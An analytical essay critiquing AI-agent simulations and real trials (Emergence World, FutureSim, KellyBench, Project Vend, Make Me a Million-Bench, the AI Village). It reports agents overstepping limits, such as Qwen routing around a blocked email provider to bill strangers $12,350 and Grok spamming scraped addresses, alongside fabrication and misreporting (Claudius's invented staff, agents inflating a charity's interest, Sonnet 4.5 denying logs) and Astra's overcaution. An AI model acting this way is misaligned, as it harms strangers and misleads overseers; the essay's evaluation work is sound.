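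Kade committed all three. A Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. The study defines crime as only punches, thefts and arson, so the threat isn't a crime and the count should be two. The blog post generalizes from Kade to "Claude-based agents", which it says "adopted coercive tactics".

These numbers are too small to show that Kade became more likely to commit crimes. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town but only 1,826 in Claude's town. At the mixed town's rate, about 1.3 violations would be expected in 1,826 actions, and the chance of seeing none would be 26%. That calculation treats the violations as independent, but they all came from one quarrel, so they are closer to a single event. Counting them as one raises the chance of seeing none to 64%. The other nine agents in Claude's town also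 committed no crimes, which makes a real difference more plausible, but nobody had provoked them by burning down their homes.

The arson suggests a different explanation, that Kade was retaliating. A Claude agent in any town might steal from someone who had twice burned down its home, and this situation never arose in Claude's town. Drift would be a more convincing explanation if Kade had attacked agents that had done it no harm, or had kept committing crimes afterwards, but it did neither.

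Claude's agents seem to have deceived less in the mixed town. The audit verified 18 deceptions in Claude's town and none by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. This difference may also be chance. If ten agents produce about six episodes, two agents would produce about one, so finding none would not be surprising. But anyone who takes the three violations as evidence that the mixed town made Claude's agents behave worse should also take the lack of deceptions as evidence that it made them behave better.

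### Why Grok's agents committed fewer crimes

The change in Grok is much larger. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to the influence of a "low-violation majority", but they also praise the Claude pair for continuing its research despite a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions have some basis, since eight of the ten agents committed few violations and the other two committed over 200 between them. But if the same town can be described either way, its influence could explain a rise in violations as easily as a fall.

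The choice of characters is one of several other explanations that fit the same figures. Only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox ran on Grok in the mixed town, whereas the rate for Grok's own town covers all ten characters, including Anchor, whose job was to create conflict. Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model and not the role. But in the mixed town, Flora's violation rate was 7.8% and Anchor's was 0.6%, although both ran on Gemini. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would remove this problem and require only the existing logs.

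Another possibility is that Grok agents retaliate when attacked and the others mostly don't. Suppose a Grok agent answered 90% of the attacks on it with another attack, and other models never did. In a town full of Grok agents, each unprovoked attack would then start a fight averaging ten attacks, including the first. In the mixed town, only two of a Grok agent's nine neighbours also run on Grok, so most fights would end after the first attack and the average would be three. The number of attacks would fall by 70% without any Grok agent changing its norms or learning from its neighbours. This would still be an effect of who the agents' neighbours were, as in the Arena, but it wouldn't be drift.

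Need could matter as well. Agents in the mixed town gave each other 4.44 credits per agent per day, the most of any town that survived to the end, which may have given them less reason to steal.

The two Grok groups may have used slightly different models. The paper lists a "non-reasoning" version of Grok 4.1 Fast for the Grok town and just "grok-4-1-fast" for the mixed town. The shorter name may be an abbreviation. If it isn't, the groups differed in their model as well as their neighbours.

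Finally, this compares only two towns. Repeating both simulations would show how much Grok's violation rate varies under the same setup. Researchers could then separate the remaining explanations by using Grok to run different characters.

### Three totals for one town

Akkil and colleagues report three figures for violations in the mixed town: 352 crimes in their blog post, and 237 and 600 in their paper. The 600 is the unchecked output of the judge, which counted failed attempts, diary entries about crimes and suspected lies as separate violations.

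The gap between 352 and 237 is harder to explain. The 237 comes from a table that breaks down violence, theft and arson by agent. The 352 might also include 115 threats that the table left out, since Akkil and colleagues' project page lists intimidation as part of the crime indicator. But the table seems to count at least one threat as violence, because it lists an act of violence by Kade, whose only violation other than theft was the threat against Flora.

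The arson figures don't match either. The table lists 28 fires for Flora, but a description of the run elsewhere in the paper lists 56. In a threat on day 10, Kade mentioned 27 burned buildings, and Flora burned another 12 on day 12, so 28 is too low if Kade counted correctly. Using 56 would raise the total to 265, still 87 short of the blog post's figure.

The difference affects the paper's conclusions. According to the table, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the violations. If other agents committed all 115 missing violations, the pair's share would be 61%. Grok's rate was probably still lower in the mixed town than in its own. If every agent's count is too low by the same proportion, Grok's rate in the mixed town was about 0.65%, a seventh of the rate in its own town. The mixed town's total is best given as a range until someone recounts the crimes in the log.

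### The authors' caveats and the headlines

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They present the study as an illustration of what the platform can do, make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and don't claim that the models caused the differences. They also acknowledge that the simulation represents crime and governance imperfectly.

Emergence World sometimes makes stronger claims. Its definition of the crime indicator attributes a high count to the model, not the environment. The blog post also generalizes from one town, calling the tension between creativity and stability a "fundamental trade-off" because Gemini's town was both the most inventive and the most violent.

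Most of the coverage left out the caveats. Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) gave the crime totals without mentioning that each town was one run out of several. Its headline also called Claude the safest on the basis of a blog post with no figures on deception. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reported that the agents were inclined to crime because they had enough time to develop distinct personalities, but Grok's agents had their first fight within hours.

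Other reports got the results wrong. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had 683 crimes. heise's *Research simulation* presents the mixed town as a second attempt after every model had failed alone. In fact, the five towns ran in parallel, and everyone in Claude's town survived. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes the result as "chaos" every time.

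Emergence AI published a second study, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. According to *AI模拟实验现失控行为* (2026), by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the study ran seven identical towns for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted a false story without checking it and voted to kill another agent. Staged shocks could help settle the question about Kade. In the first study, only the mixed town happened to have an arsonist who burned down a Claude agent's home. Researchers could stage the same fire in an all-Claude town and a mixed one, repeating each run several times, to see whether Claude's response depends on its neighbours or only on the fire.

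## FutureSim: replaying real events in order

FutureSim, which Goel and colleagues released in May 2026, takes its events from the news. The simulated businesses and towns, by contrast, run on rules that people had to write, such as the price formula in Vending-Bench and the voting threshold in Emergence World. FutureSim releases real articles day by day, from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026, while an agent forecasts outcomes such as who will win the Super Bowl or become prime minister of Nepal. The researchers already know the answers, which are missing from a model's training data if that data ended early enough.

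### One simulated day

Each morning the agent gets the date and a file of 330 questions, with the background and its latest forecast for each. It can search an archive that holds 7.1 million articles at the start and grows by about 2,800 a day. It has no access to the live web.

To make a forecast, the agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. It decides which questions to work on and for how long, then moves to the next day. The environment adds the new articles, reveals the answers to any settled questions, and shows the agent its scores. The agent's forecasts stand until it changes them, and it keeps its saved notes and programs. It needs the notes because a run is far too long to fit in its context. GPT-5.5 used 12.4 million tokens in one run.

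The score for each question is

score = 1 − Σ(p − y)²

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent left it out. p is the probability the agent gave to an answer, and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. An agent scores 1 if it gives the correct answer a probability of 1, 0 if it makes no forecast, and −1 if it gives a wrong answer a probability of 1.

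On the Nepal question, GPT-5.5 at one point gave Balendra Shah 34%, Khagendra Sunar 18%, Sushila Karki 12%, Kulman Ghising 8% and Gagan Thapa 5%, and left the other 23% unassigned. Shah became prime minister, so this forecast scores

1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²) = 0.51

If someone not on the list had won, it would have scored −0.17.

Under this rule, an agent gets its highest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose an agent names only Shah and believes he has a 34% chance. If it reports a probability p, its expected score is 2 × 0.34 × p − p², which is highest when p is 0.34. If it claims certainty, its expected score is −0.32. An agent that always claims certainty must be right more than half the time to beat an agent that makes no forecasts.

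### Results for five models

Goel and colleagues ran each model three times, in its maker's coding harness or a recommended one. GPT-5.5 did best, with a correct top answer on about 25% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 came second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus all scored below zero, so they would have done better by making no forecasts. GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%.

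A FutureSim run produces 330 separate scores, unlike a year of Vending-Bench. If the questions were independent, the standard error of GPT-5.5's accuracy would be 2.4 percentage points. The true figure is probably larger, because half of the questions are about diplomacy or war and several may depend on the same conflict. In a test of the top four models, all four missed the same 229 questions and answered the same 33 correctly, so any differences in their accuracy came from the other 68.

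### Tests of search, memory and harness

Goel and colleagues varied what GPT-5.5 could read and when it made its forecasts.

| Condition | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| Normal run, with news arriving daily | 24.8% |
| Same run, with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Each question on its own, one day before its answer, with full search | 31.2% |
| Same, but with a single search for the question's title | about 16% |

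Without new articles, the model kept revising its forecasts and became more confident, until its average score fell below zero. The new articles therefore helped, and so did searching several times.

The 31.2% comes from essentially a fixed test on the same questions. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent is inefficient at updating its forecasts, based on the gap between 24.8% and 31.2%. However, the gap may partly reflect how much work the model did on each question, since it could put its full effort into each one in the fixed version but had to divide its effort among hundreds in the long simulation. The fixed version also had no better probability score, despite its higher accuracy.

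Another experiment started every model from Qwen3.6 Plus's poor forecasts. None got the average score back up to zero, although they received feedback that their forecasts were scoring badly. Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat their own old notes as established facts. Notes were still useful overall, since all three models in the memory test did worse when they couldn't write and reread them.

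The harness had a large effect on scores. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days, so the researchers added instructions to keep updating. They also built an improved harness that reports how much context is left, keeps notes on each question and makes the agent update them before the day ends. With these changes, the models that had scored below zero rose above it. The researchers tested the changes together, so the result doesn't show which helped most.

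### What replay gains and what it gives up

Replaying real events removes the need to invent how a war or an election develops. Every model also meets the same events, which a seed can't guarantee once two simulated companies have diverged. Some forecasts can also be compared with human ones, because people were betting on the same questions on the prediction market Polymarket. GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market on the Super Bowl, but did much worse on the Grammys and a UK constituency election. These individual examples don't show whether the model or the market is better overall.

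The cost is that the agent can't change anything that happens. The state therefore has two parts:

world(t+1) = the recorded events of day t+1

agent(t+1) = g(agent(t), action(t), world(t))

The second part contains the agent's notes and current forecasts, and it is the only part the agent's actions can change. If the agent gives Shah a 1% chance one day, it can raise that to 60% the next, and the earlier mistake doesn't affect which articles are available. The drinks stall owner who spent the last $30 on a second order couldn't correct the mistake this way.

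FutureSim can therefore show a narrow kind of compounding, in which an agent's earlier beliefs distort its later ones, but not how a model handles debt, a damaged reputation or a promise it has broken. Goel and colleagues accept this limit because the alternative would be to simulate a world that never existed.

### KellyBench: a replay with money at stake

A replay can include some lasting consequences if the agent has its own money. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) has models bet through the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, the top division of English football. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, places at least one bet, and then receives the results and new player statistics. It can write programs to predict matches from decades of past data. Its bets can't affect the matches or the odds, but each loss leaves it with less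 to stake later.

The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet:

share of money to stake = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on a winning £1 bet. If a team has a 50% chance of winning and r is £1.20, the formula gives a stake of 8.3% of the money. A small error in the prediction can make such a bet lose money on average. If the true chance is only 45%, the average loss is 1p per pound staked.

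Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. They also tested two people and Dixon–Coles, a 1997 statistical model of football, once each.

| Player | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person experienced in football models | +5.1% | | |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
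| Dixon–Coles | −15.4% | | |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

An agent that bet a penny on each matchday would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220 starting money, or about 0.5%. Every model lost more than that on average. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% makes it hard to profit, but some of the losses came from failures to carry out a plan. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function and never used it, then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the season over while it was still going.

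The human result is weak evidence that people do better, because the experienced player made only 39 bets and, by that player's own model, had a 38% chance of losing money overall. All the runs also use the same season, which averaged 3.28 goals a match compared with the usual 2.67. A strategy that favoured high-scoring games would have benefited in every run, much as a CEO-Bench strategy can happen to suit seed 42.

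### Answers that leak through search and question choice

A replay measures forecasting only if the agent can't look up the answers. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but later information often gets through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked about 390 forecasting questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had been updated after their publication date, and others linked to newer stories in a sidebar.

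When Goel and colleagues tried the Brave search service on a simulated 30 January, it returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists in an Olympic ski race held on 8 February. FutureSim therefore uses stored copies of articles that nobody can update later, and isolates the agent from the web and the folders for future days. The model that ranks the search results finished training in mid-2025, so it can't rank an article higher because of what happened afterwards.

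*LEAF* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, uses AI agents to check dates and remove later information. Without this filter, one leaked article raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast from 0% to 92%. Experts who checked 500 of *LEAF*'s event descriptions found later information in eight. FutureSim's frozen archive removes the main cause of such leaks, but the published tests don't measure how many remain.

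The choice of questions can also reveal information about the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which Goel co-wrote, warns that researchers who write questions from later news already know which events mattered. FutureSim's questions come from Al Jazeera articles that contain the answers. Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could answer too early, and kept only 330 questions from more than 10,000 source articles. But a question based on a report that something happened will seldom have "nothing happened" as its answer. This may be why DeepSeek lost points with forecasts such as "no new appointment". An agent that worked out how the questions were made could score higher without knowing any more about the world.

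### Answers that leak through training

A frozen archive can't keep the answers from a model that learned them in training. The table compares the dates of FutureSim's questions with the cutoff dates given in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* and in three Anthropic pages, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview*.

| Model | Cutoff | Questions settled after it |
|---|---|---|
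| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 330 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 330 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | January 2026 | at least 208 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0 |

The original comparison is sound if these dates are accurate, but the same questions are no longer a fair test of Anthropic's newest models. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Fable 5.2 would require events from after June 2026. Goel and colleagues plan to keep adding new questions and articles, but scores from different periods aren't directly comparable, so researchers would also have to rerun the older models.

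Even a partial memory of the outcome can inflate a model's score considerably. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a leaked forecast as a mixture of the true answer and the forecast the model would make without leakage. If a model without leakage would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, its squared error would be 0.6² = 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

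Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't reliably detect leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period close to their training, and this advantage can look like leakage. It could also have helped GPT-5.5 in FutureSim, because its training data ended at least three months later than Opus 4.6's, though the news archive should make up some of the difference. A better check would use an outside reference, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) recommends giving a model only a date, asking for the outcome, and comparing its answers with those of models that cannot have seen later text.

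The problem is more serious in KellyBench, because the season ended before every tested model's cutoff. Grady and colleagues rely on telling agents to follow a rules-based strategy and threatening to ban those that don't. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but must use its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues found no sign in the logs that any agent had exploited such memories.

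Evidence from other forecasting tasks suggests that this guard is weak. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what they could have known before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between questions whose answers the models could have learned in training and those whose answers they could not. The remaining gap was larger for models trained for extended reasoning, although almost 99% of their written reasoning did not mention later events. In KellyBench, a model that remembered that the season had unusually few draws could lower its estimates for draws without explaining why.

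Grady and colleagues point out that the models lost money despite any leaked answers they remembered. Such answers should normally help, so their conclusion that these models couldn't reliably beat the bookmakers is fairly safe. The ranking, in which GPT-5.4 finished first, is less safe because some models may have remembered more than others.

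## Trials in the real world as a check on simulations

FutureSim and KellyBench use real events, but their agents can't change them. Other projects have given models real shops, bank accounts and email addresses, so the models' decisions affect real people. These trials are the most direct check on whether simulation results hold in the real world.

### Project Vend: the simulator's code in a real shop

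In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Backlund and Petersson recall in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they built the first version in about three days. They used almost the same code as Vending-Bench but replaced the simulated parts, such as the sales, with real ones. As in the simulation, the model chose the stock, set the prices and kept notes. It paid Andon Labs staff by the hour to fill the shelves.

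Some of the shop was still staged. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the model's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which supplied the goods without telling the model who it was dealing with. The important change from a simulation was that the customers were real people, Anthropic employees who could message the model on Slack, a workplace chat service, to request products or complain.

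The shop lost money, and some of its failures resembled those in Vending-Bench. In the simulation, models had acted as if goods were in storage when they weren't. The model running the real shop, which the staff called Claudius, told customers for a time to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After Anthropic employees objected that it had no body, Claudius sent many emails to the company's security staff.

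This resembles the simulated run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported its $2 fee to the FBI. In both cases the model held on to a false belief and appealed to an authority when events contradicted it. Claudius recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day, which it used to explain away the episode. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines run by six models, provides a second parallel. In both the simulation and a real trial, a model's language escalated while it waited for someone else to act. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. At one of the real sites, customers wanted refunds, and the Andon Labs staff who handled them were slow to respond. After about 30 minutes of silence, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 filled its reasoning with text in capital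 letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse."

### Customers who bargain

In Vending-Bench, a formula determines what customers buy, and they can't ask for a discount, so the simulation could not have predicted one of the shop's main failures. Anthropic's employees persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius said it would stop giving discounts, but it started again within days.

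A model scores well in the simulation by talking simulated suppliers into low prices. Its score may be weak evidence of whether customers can talk it into charging low prices itself.

The custom orders were also new. Backlund and Petersson had expected the model to compare the sales of different snacks and try out new ones, but after one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began ordering metal objects and other speciality items. The shop had never sold these items, so Claudius could not work out prices from past sales, as a good player does in Vending-Bench. It had to research what each item cost, and it often quoted a price without doing so. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius resold at a loss. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online,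 Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

However, real customers aren't necessarily typical. Anthropic's employees started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. At each of the locations in the *Safety Report*, people usually made several such attempts a day. Andon Labs accepts that these attempts may make the trials less realistic, but values them as a free safety test. Customers simulated by a formula put too little pressure on a shopkeeper, and an office full of AI researchers probably puts on too much, so an ordinary shop would fall somewhere in between.

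By August 2025 the seven machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, but none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs. At one site, Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It then calculated that filling the orders would cost about $493,000 and cancelled them after asking Andon Labs for advice, so having a human available to ask prevented most of the loss.

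### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a much healthier business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7, but much else had changed too. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser to compare suppliers, and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes.

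It also had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose job was to keep it focused on profit. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite its manager. Some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

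The better results can't be credited to the newer models alone, because the tools, instructions, management and customers' behaviour also changed within a few months. The customers were staff, and they were getting tired of asking for discounts. By contrast, Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same tools and rules.

The agents remained easy to mislead. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard, for less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on the new manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that he had been voted in as the real chief executive. A simulation contains only the situations its builders think of, and they would probably not think to include a ban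 on onion contracts.

### Make Me a Million-Bench: fifteen businesses, fifteen losses

Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, is much closer to a controlled comparison. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the conditions. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting and email. The models couldn't rely on human help or contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

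All fifteen businesses lost money. The table shows each business's result from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with averages and standard errors calculated from those figures.

| Model | Five results | Average | Standard error | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | $43 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | $76 | 11 |
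| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | $33 | 1 |

With five results, the 95% interval for Fable's average is

−$203 ± 2.78 × $76, or from a loss of about $415 to a profit of about $10

Astra came first, but its lead of $113 over Fable is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about $325 in Astra's favour to about $100 in Fable's. Half of Fable's total loss came from one business, which printed funeral programmes at a day's notice, and its other four businesses lost an average of $128. Astra's lead of $167 over Neon is more certain, with an interval of roughly $40 to $290.

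The sales suggest a different ranking. Five of the fifteen businesses sold something, and four of those were Fable's. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that one of the models would have at least four of the five would be about 5%. This is stronger evidence of a difference than Astra's lead over Fable in profit, although Fable spent the most and so had more opportunities to sell.

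### First place without a sale

Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Some arithmetic shows why this could work. All twelve sales came from Google advertisements, so a business's profit was roughly

profit = n × (c × r − k) − other costs

where n is the number of clicks it bought, c the share of clicks that led to a sale, r the revenue per sale and k the price of a click. If c × r is less than k, every click loses money on average and the best choice of n is zero.

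Fable turned 1.7% of its clicks into sales. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks. Its revenue was $698, or $1.08 a click, while its total spending, which is its revenue plus its losses, came to about $1,711, or $2.64 a click. To break even with the same clicks and prices, it would have needed to turn 4.2% of them into sales. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people, so a typical human rate would have brought Fable close to breaking even. (That comparison may be a little unfair to Fable, whose shops were at most three days old.)

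Astra did little, but it did try to sell. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, which made up nearly three quarters of its losses. A model that left its $1,000 untouched would have finished $89 ahead of Astra. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Much of its inactivity therefore looks more like caution than calculation.

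First place here means losing the least money, and the order depends heavily on how much each model spent. If the ranking used revenue per dollar spent, Fable would come first with 41 cents, Neon second with 9 cents and Astra last with nothing. An investor would want neither ranking on its own, because ranking by losses rewards a manager who keeps the shop closed, and ranking by revenue per dollar could reward one who makes a few lucky sales on a tiny budget.

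The short run also puts businesses that invest at a disadvantage, because one that pays for a website and some advertising in its first three days may need weeks to earn the money back, much as in the 50-day version of CEO-Bench. Late November is also an unusual time to start a shop, which may explain why one of Fable's businesses sold something related to Santa.

### Seven models and eleven visitors

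Bottleneck Labs ran a looser trial a few months earlier, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave each of seven models $300, an unrestricted computer, up to 72 hours and a one-sentence prompt to make as much money as they could. The models made no money except for $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

The zero revenue is hard to interpret because all the agents together attracted only eleven genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors normally buy something, there is a 64% chance that none of eleven would. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the products were any good, and it can't rank the models by revenue. The obstacle was finding customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had run into the same problem in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an earlier 24-hour trial in which it took over an existing phone app. It improved the code, then spent most of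 the day looking for a way to reach people. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

The logs are more informative about conduct. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of people who had posted in job-seeking threads on the Hacker News forum and sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 checked strangers' software projects without being asked and emailed them the results. When its email provider blocked it, it switched to a payment service that sends invoices by email and billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs early and cancelled the invoices.

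Other agents did very little. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Kimi K2.6 did much the same in MerchantBench after it gave up on its shop. Sleeping does reduce computing costs, which were much larger than the agents' own spending. The seven agents spent about $360 from their accounts, while running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. Andon Labs hasn't published the computing costs of Make Me a Million-Bench, but $400 per business would be more than fourteen of the fifteen losses in the table.

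The two trials can't show which models behave better, because their rules and prompts differed. Andon Labs banned contacting strangers, while Bottleneck Labs had no such rule and used a prompt that pushed for making money right away. When a form asked for a date of birth, Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to because it would be a false statement about identity. This is a real difference in how the models handled a similar problem, but it is based on only a handful of incidents.

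### The AI Village: a shared world with real people in it

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, is a real-world counterpart to the simulated towns. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and all the agents share a group chat. Every one to four weeks, the organisers set a new goal, such as raising money for charity or attracting readers to a blog. The agents can email real people, who can reply.

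It began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. By the end of that year, 19 models had worked on 16 goals. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* counts 27 agents working eight hours a day, which is 216 agent-hours a day, up from eight at the start.

In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, and recruited 39 participants for an experiment, which had no control group. According to AI Village's own review of the year, Claude models did best on nearly every goal. In a contest to sell merchandise, Claude Opus 4 earned a $126 profit, compared with about $40 for its competitors. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 often dropped the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that it was trapped, and published a plea for help.

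Several features of the Village make it hard to know how much of this is due to the models. Seven of the 19 were Claude models, so one of them would have come first fairly often by chance, though far from always. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with a single memory. Gemini had recorded its failed clicks in its notes as software faults, and so expected more faults. A fresh copy might never have reached that conclusion. The organisers describe the Village as showing what agents can do, not as a controlled experiment.

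Conditions also changed from one goal to the next. At first, people could advise the agents in the chat, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the charity money in that period. The organisers closed the chat to the public partway through the merchandise contest. They also lengthened the working day, added models, and retired some that couldn't use the tools or kept disrupting the others. Comparing one model's results in April with another's in December therefore means comparing models that had different goals and worked with different agents.

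The most useful comparisons are between models that had the same goal at the same time. When the agents built a digital museum, Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight. In a chess tournament, Opus completed 15 games and Sonnet completed eight. These figures measure pace, not quality, and come from one copy of each model, but the two worked under the same conditions. The review's broader claim that agents improved a lot during the year is fairly persuasive. The later agents may have benefited from longer hours, but they had less human advice than the early ones.

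### False beliefs that spread

The Village supports the idea that an agent's performance depends on the others around it. While planning an event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed in the list and wasted more than eight hours on it. Agents can also help each other. In a contest to play as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games were going well, and others copied them and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, the agents stayed with whatever game they had started. The repeat deliberately changed one condition, which is unusual in the Village, and its result suggests that the chat caused the difference.

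Kozobarich describes a game with secret saboteurs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. The same thing could happen in a simulated town, but in the Village false beliefs also reach outsiders. The agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. One of them, Heifer International, politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as evidence of interest, and after several rounds of note-taking they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

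The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did. The search could find only intentions that an agent had written down. Agents in the Village also made many false claims without any sign of intent to deceive.

Simulation awareness can also be a problem in real-world trials. On the last day of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning described the date as "Day 274" of "this simulation", although the model was connected to the real internet and could email real people.

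### Simulations that start from a real history

Real deployments are almost impossible to repeat. In Stockholm, Andon Labs had Google's Gemini manage a café with human baristas. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening in mid-April, but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, and the results seemed to improve. But Petersson pointed out in a talk that only Gemini had managed the café during the rush of publicity after its launch.

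The café's anecdotes are still instructive. Gemini gave a customer a 99% discount. GPT refused to give an influencer anything free in return for publicity that might have been valuable. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, GPT replied that they were ideal because there were no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. Vending-Bench would not reveal this mistake because its machine is always open.

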